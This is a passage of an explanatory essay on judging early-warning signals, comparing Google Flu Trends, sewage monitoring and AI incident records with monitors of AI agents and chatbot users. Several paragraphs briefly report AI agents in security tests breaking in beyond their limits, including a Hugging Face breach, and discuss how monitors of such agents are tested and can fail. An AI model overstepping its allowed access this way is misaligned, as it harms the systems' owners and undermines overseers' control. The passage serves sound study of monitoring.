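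Repeated flags help if the classifier's mistakes are independent, but often they aren't. A novelist writing about a shooting may trigger the classifier every evening for the same reason. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several chats in which the user seems fixated on violence. A pause is easy to reverse, so it suits evidence this weak better than a call to the police.

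Combining signals helps most when they have different weaknesses. If relatives report 30% of attackers and 1 in 100,000 other people, as in the last row, and do so for reasons unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, then most people who are both flagged by the classifier and reported by relatives are real attackers. But requiring both signals means missing the 70% of attackers whose relatives report nothing.

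A flag is much more likely to be correct when the classifier monitors AI agents in security tests. Anthropic's July 2026 search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a classifier as accurate as the one in the example would produce about 24 false flags for each true one, and a small team could read them all. Hindsight is therefore a weaker objection to monitoring agents in tests like these than to predicting violence by users.

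### Referrals without a denominator

From July to September 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases of possible violence to the authorities. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say how many users or conversations these came from, how many led to charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports about two cases.

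One case concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

Even complete figures would be hard to interpret, because no attack follows either a referral that prevents one or a false alarm. Researchers would need other evidence, such as whether the police found weapons or preparations. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not said which measures the reports will contain.

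### Testing a monitor on a known incident

Companies face the same problem when they test a new monitor on an old incident. OpenAI did this when it claimed that its current reasoning monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Engineers who know what happened can adjust a monitor until it flags the right records. An early page can also be a coincidence. The breach came about three days after the agents regained internet access. A monitor that paged staff at random once a day, on average, would have a 95% chance of paging them at least once in those three days. If it paged them once a month, the chance would be about 10%.

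OpenAI also reports that the classifiers it uses to block dangerous cybersecurity requests in its products would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym asks models to write attacks, so the classifiers would probably also have flagged agents that stayed within their limits. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters objects more broadly that being able to detect misbehavior in one agent's record is different from raising useful alerts across millions of records.

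For a fair test, developers would finalize the monitor and its threshold first, then run it on records they had not used to build it, including many from periods without an incident. They would give the monitor only the data available at each moment and date each alert to the time someone would have received it. The people judging the alerts would not know which records ended in an incident.

The results should include missed incidents and false alarms at several thresholds. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) recommends showing this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of real events caught against the share of harmless cases flagged. If a monitor is no better than chance, the two shares are equal at every threshold. A company can measure false alarms on its existing records,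 but it has few real incidents on which to measure misses.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is an unusually well-measured example of a monitor that failed in an emergency and seemed to succeed after its developers refitted it. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate flu activity from web searches. Its developers compared 50 million common searches with official data on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. The estimates came out one to two weeks before the official figures, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

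In the spring of 2009, a new H1N1 flu virus spread to the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google Flu Trends estimates with medical surveillance. Nationally, Flu Trends registered only 3% of the excess illness that spring. In New York City, where the wave was worse than any other flu epidemic that decade, it registered 2%. The estimates were still timely, but they showed almost nothing unusual.

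Google Flu Trends was trained on ordinary flu seasons, and people searched differently in the pandemic. Staff at Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined the change in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). They found that searches about complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis, which made up almost half of the model's search volume, were less common than expected. The virus also arrived in spring, when people with flu may use different search terms than in winter.

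Google refitted the model in September 2009 with data from the first months of the pandemic. The new version reproduced 94% of the spring's excess illness nationally, but only 28% in New York. Someone looking only at the national figure could have claimed that this version would have detected the pandemic. It closely followed the national wave that autumn, but in the 2012–13 season it overestimated excess illness by a factor of 2.7, and its estimates crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the medical data did.

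The eight-week lead may be less impressive than it looks, because an inflated signal will cross a fixed threshold early. Olson and colleagues suggest that media coverage may have changed what people searched for. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review of online outbreak surveillance.

### How to measure a timing reversal

One way to look for a timing reversal is cross-correlation, which shifts one series of data against another to find where they match best. Let S be the daily number of complaints and B the daily number of bad answers. For each offset k, calculate

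r(k) = the correlation between S on day t and B on day t + k.

If r(k) is highest at k = 5, complaints lead bad answers by about five days, and if it is highest at k = −5, they lag by about five days. In a timing reversal, r(k) would be highest at a negative k in routine periods and at a positive k in shocks.

Several time offsets between two series often fit almost equally well. *Correlations between Wastewater Concentrations of Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Viruses*, a study of sewage in California, tested offsets of up to 35 days in each direction. The researchers kept every offset whose correlation was within 0.05 of the highest. If the kept offsets included both leads and lags, they concluded that neither series clearly led the other.

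Researchers should estimate a signal's timing separately for each period, as *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2* does for the COVID-19 pandemic, the years after it and each wave. Pooling the periods can hide one in which the signal failed. The original Flu Trends model had a correlation of 0.91 with official data both before the 2009 pandemic and over the pandemic months as a whole, but only 0.29 in the first wave. The second wave was larger, so it dominated the combined correlation.

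Even the figure for the first wave depends on which weeks are included. Cook and colleagues excluded two weeks of intense media attention, while Olson and colleagues included them. Olson and colleagues' figures for nearly the same period imply a correlation of about 0.95. Neither number reflects the model's main fault, because estimates can rise and fall at the right times and still be far too low.

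In New York, the refitted model's estimates crossed the epidemic threshold one week after the emergency department data in the pandemic and four weeks after in the next season. By this measure, D was smaller in the pandemic but positive both times. The shifts that best aligned the two series would suggest that the timing reversed. In the autumn of 2009, the estimates matched the emergency department data best with a lead of three weeks, because they rose and peaked early. The following season, they matched best with a lag of one week. Olson and colleagues treat the three-week lead as an error.

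Slow recording of incidents can also make a signal seem earlier than it is. *Wastewater-based Epidemiology for COVID-19 Surveillance and Beyond*, a survey, notes that sewage monitoring's lead over reported cases shrank when countries began to report cases faster. In a crisis at an AI company, the lead of complaints over confirmed incidents could appear to grow if overloaded reviewers took longer than usual to confirm incidents. To avoid this, researchers should date each incident from when it began, not from when someone confirmed it.

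The count of recent incidents needs a further correction because some have not come to light yet. Epidemiologists call this correction nowcasting. If a company usually learns of 60% of incidents within a month, and it knows of 12 that began a month ago, it can estimate a total of 20. The estimate will be wrong if the shock changes how quickly people report incidents.

The record must also include early signals that no event followed. *A One-Year Wastewater-Based Surveillance Study of the Main Human Respiratory Viruses* describes coronavirus levels in the sewage of a Spanish city. In January 2021 they rose before clinical cases did, and in July the two rose at about the same time. In February and September sewage levels rose with no matching rise in the clinical data. An account of January alone would make sewage look like a reliable early warning. The February and September rises may have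 been false alarms, or clinics may have missed real infections.

### Disease surveillance methods applied to AI incidents

Disease surveillance methods have so far performed poorly on public data about AI incidents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied them to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media reports. They sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". They could check the results for driverless cars because California requires companies testing such cars to report every collision within ten days.

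Over 85 months, the two sources agreed on the phase 15.3% of the time, while chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062,

where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Late reporting did not explain the mismatch, although reports appeared an average of 170 days after an incident. Abraham and colleagues shifted the two series relative to each other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was only 0.199, with media reports lagging collisions by two months, and was not statistically significant.

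The two records even moved in opposite directions during a crisis. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a major operator, reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its collisions fell almost to zero, but incidents in the media-based record rose. Anyone relying on that record might have concluded that driverless cars were becoming more dangerous.

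Reading the reports worked better than counting them. Abraham and colleagues left out Teslas, which have a human supervisor, and concentrated on California. They identified three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo, another driverless-car company, in February 2016; Cruise's expansion in June 2022; and its withdrawal in October 2023. They thought these recovered two of the most important shifts in the collision data. The match is loose, because the nearest breaks their statistical method found in that data were in December 2021 and August 2023. The researchers also read the reports themselves and had already analyzed the collision data, so hindsight may have helped them.

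Their study of deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated imitations of real people, adjusted for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools and dated a lasting increase in risk to March 2022. That seems to be a much longer lead, since the number of recorded incidents surged about a year later. But the study used records up to September 2025, and its method finds a break by comparing the data before and after it, so nobody could have made the same calculation in March 2022.

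### How much a few shocks can show

If a signal comes first in three of four shocks, the 95% confidence interval for how often it leads runs from 19% to 99%. If it came first in 30 of 40 shocks, the interval would narrow to between 59% and 87%.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but the discoveries of July 2026 were not, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. Larger samples may not settle the question. Abraham and colleagues compared the months before and after 17 events, including fatal crashes and new regulations, and found no statistically significant change in reported driverless-car incidents after any of them.

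Investigators can also mislead themselves by choosing a signal after the shocks have happened. Suppose a company has been through four shocks and tracks 20 unrelated signals, each equally likely to lead or lag in any shock. Any one signal has a 1 in 16 chance of leading in all four, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 72%. If the company reports only that signal, it will seem to be a reliable warning.

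Companies can get more cases by staging them. Boettiger and Hastings point out that repeated experiments avoid the prosecutor's fallacy, because researchers see every run, including those in which nothing happens. An AI company can repeat experiments more easily than an ecologist can, because it can restart an agent from the same point hundreds of times, or insert simulated incidents into its logs at random moments and record when each monitor responds. User reports are harder to test this way, because a company can't responsibly expose customers to a dangerous chatbot to measure how quickly they complain.
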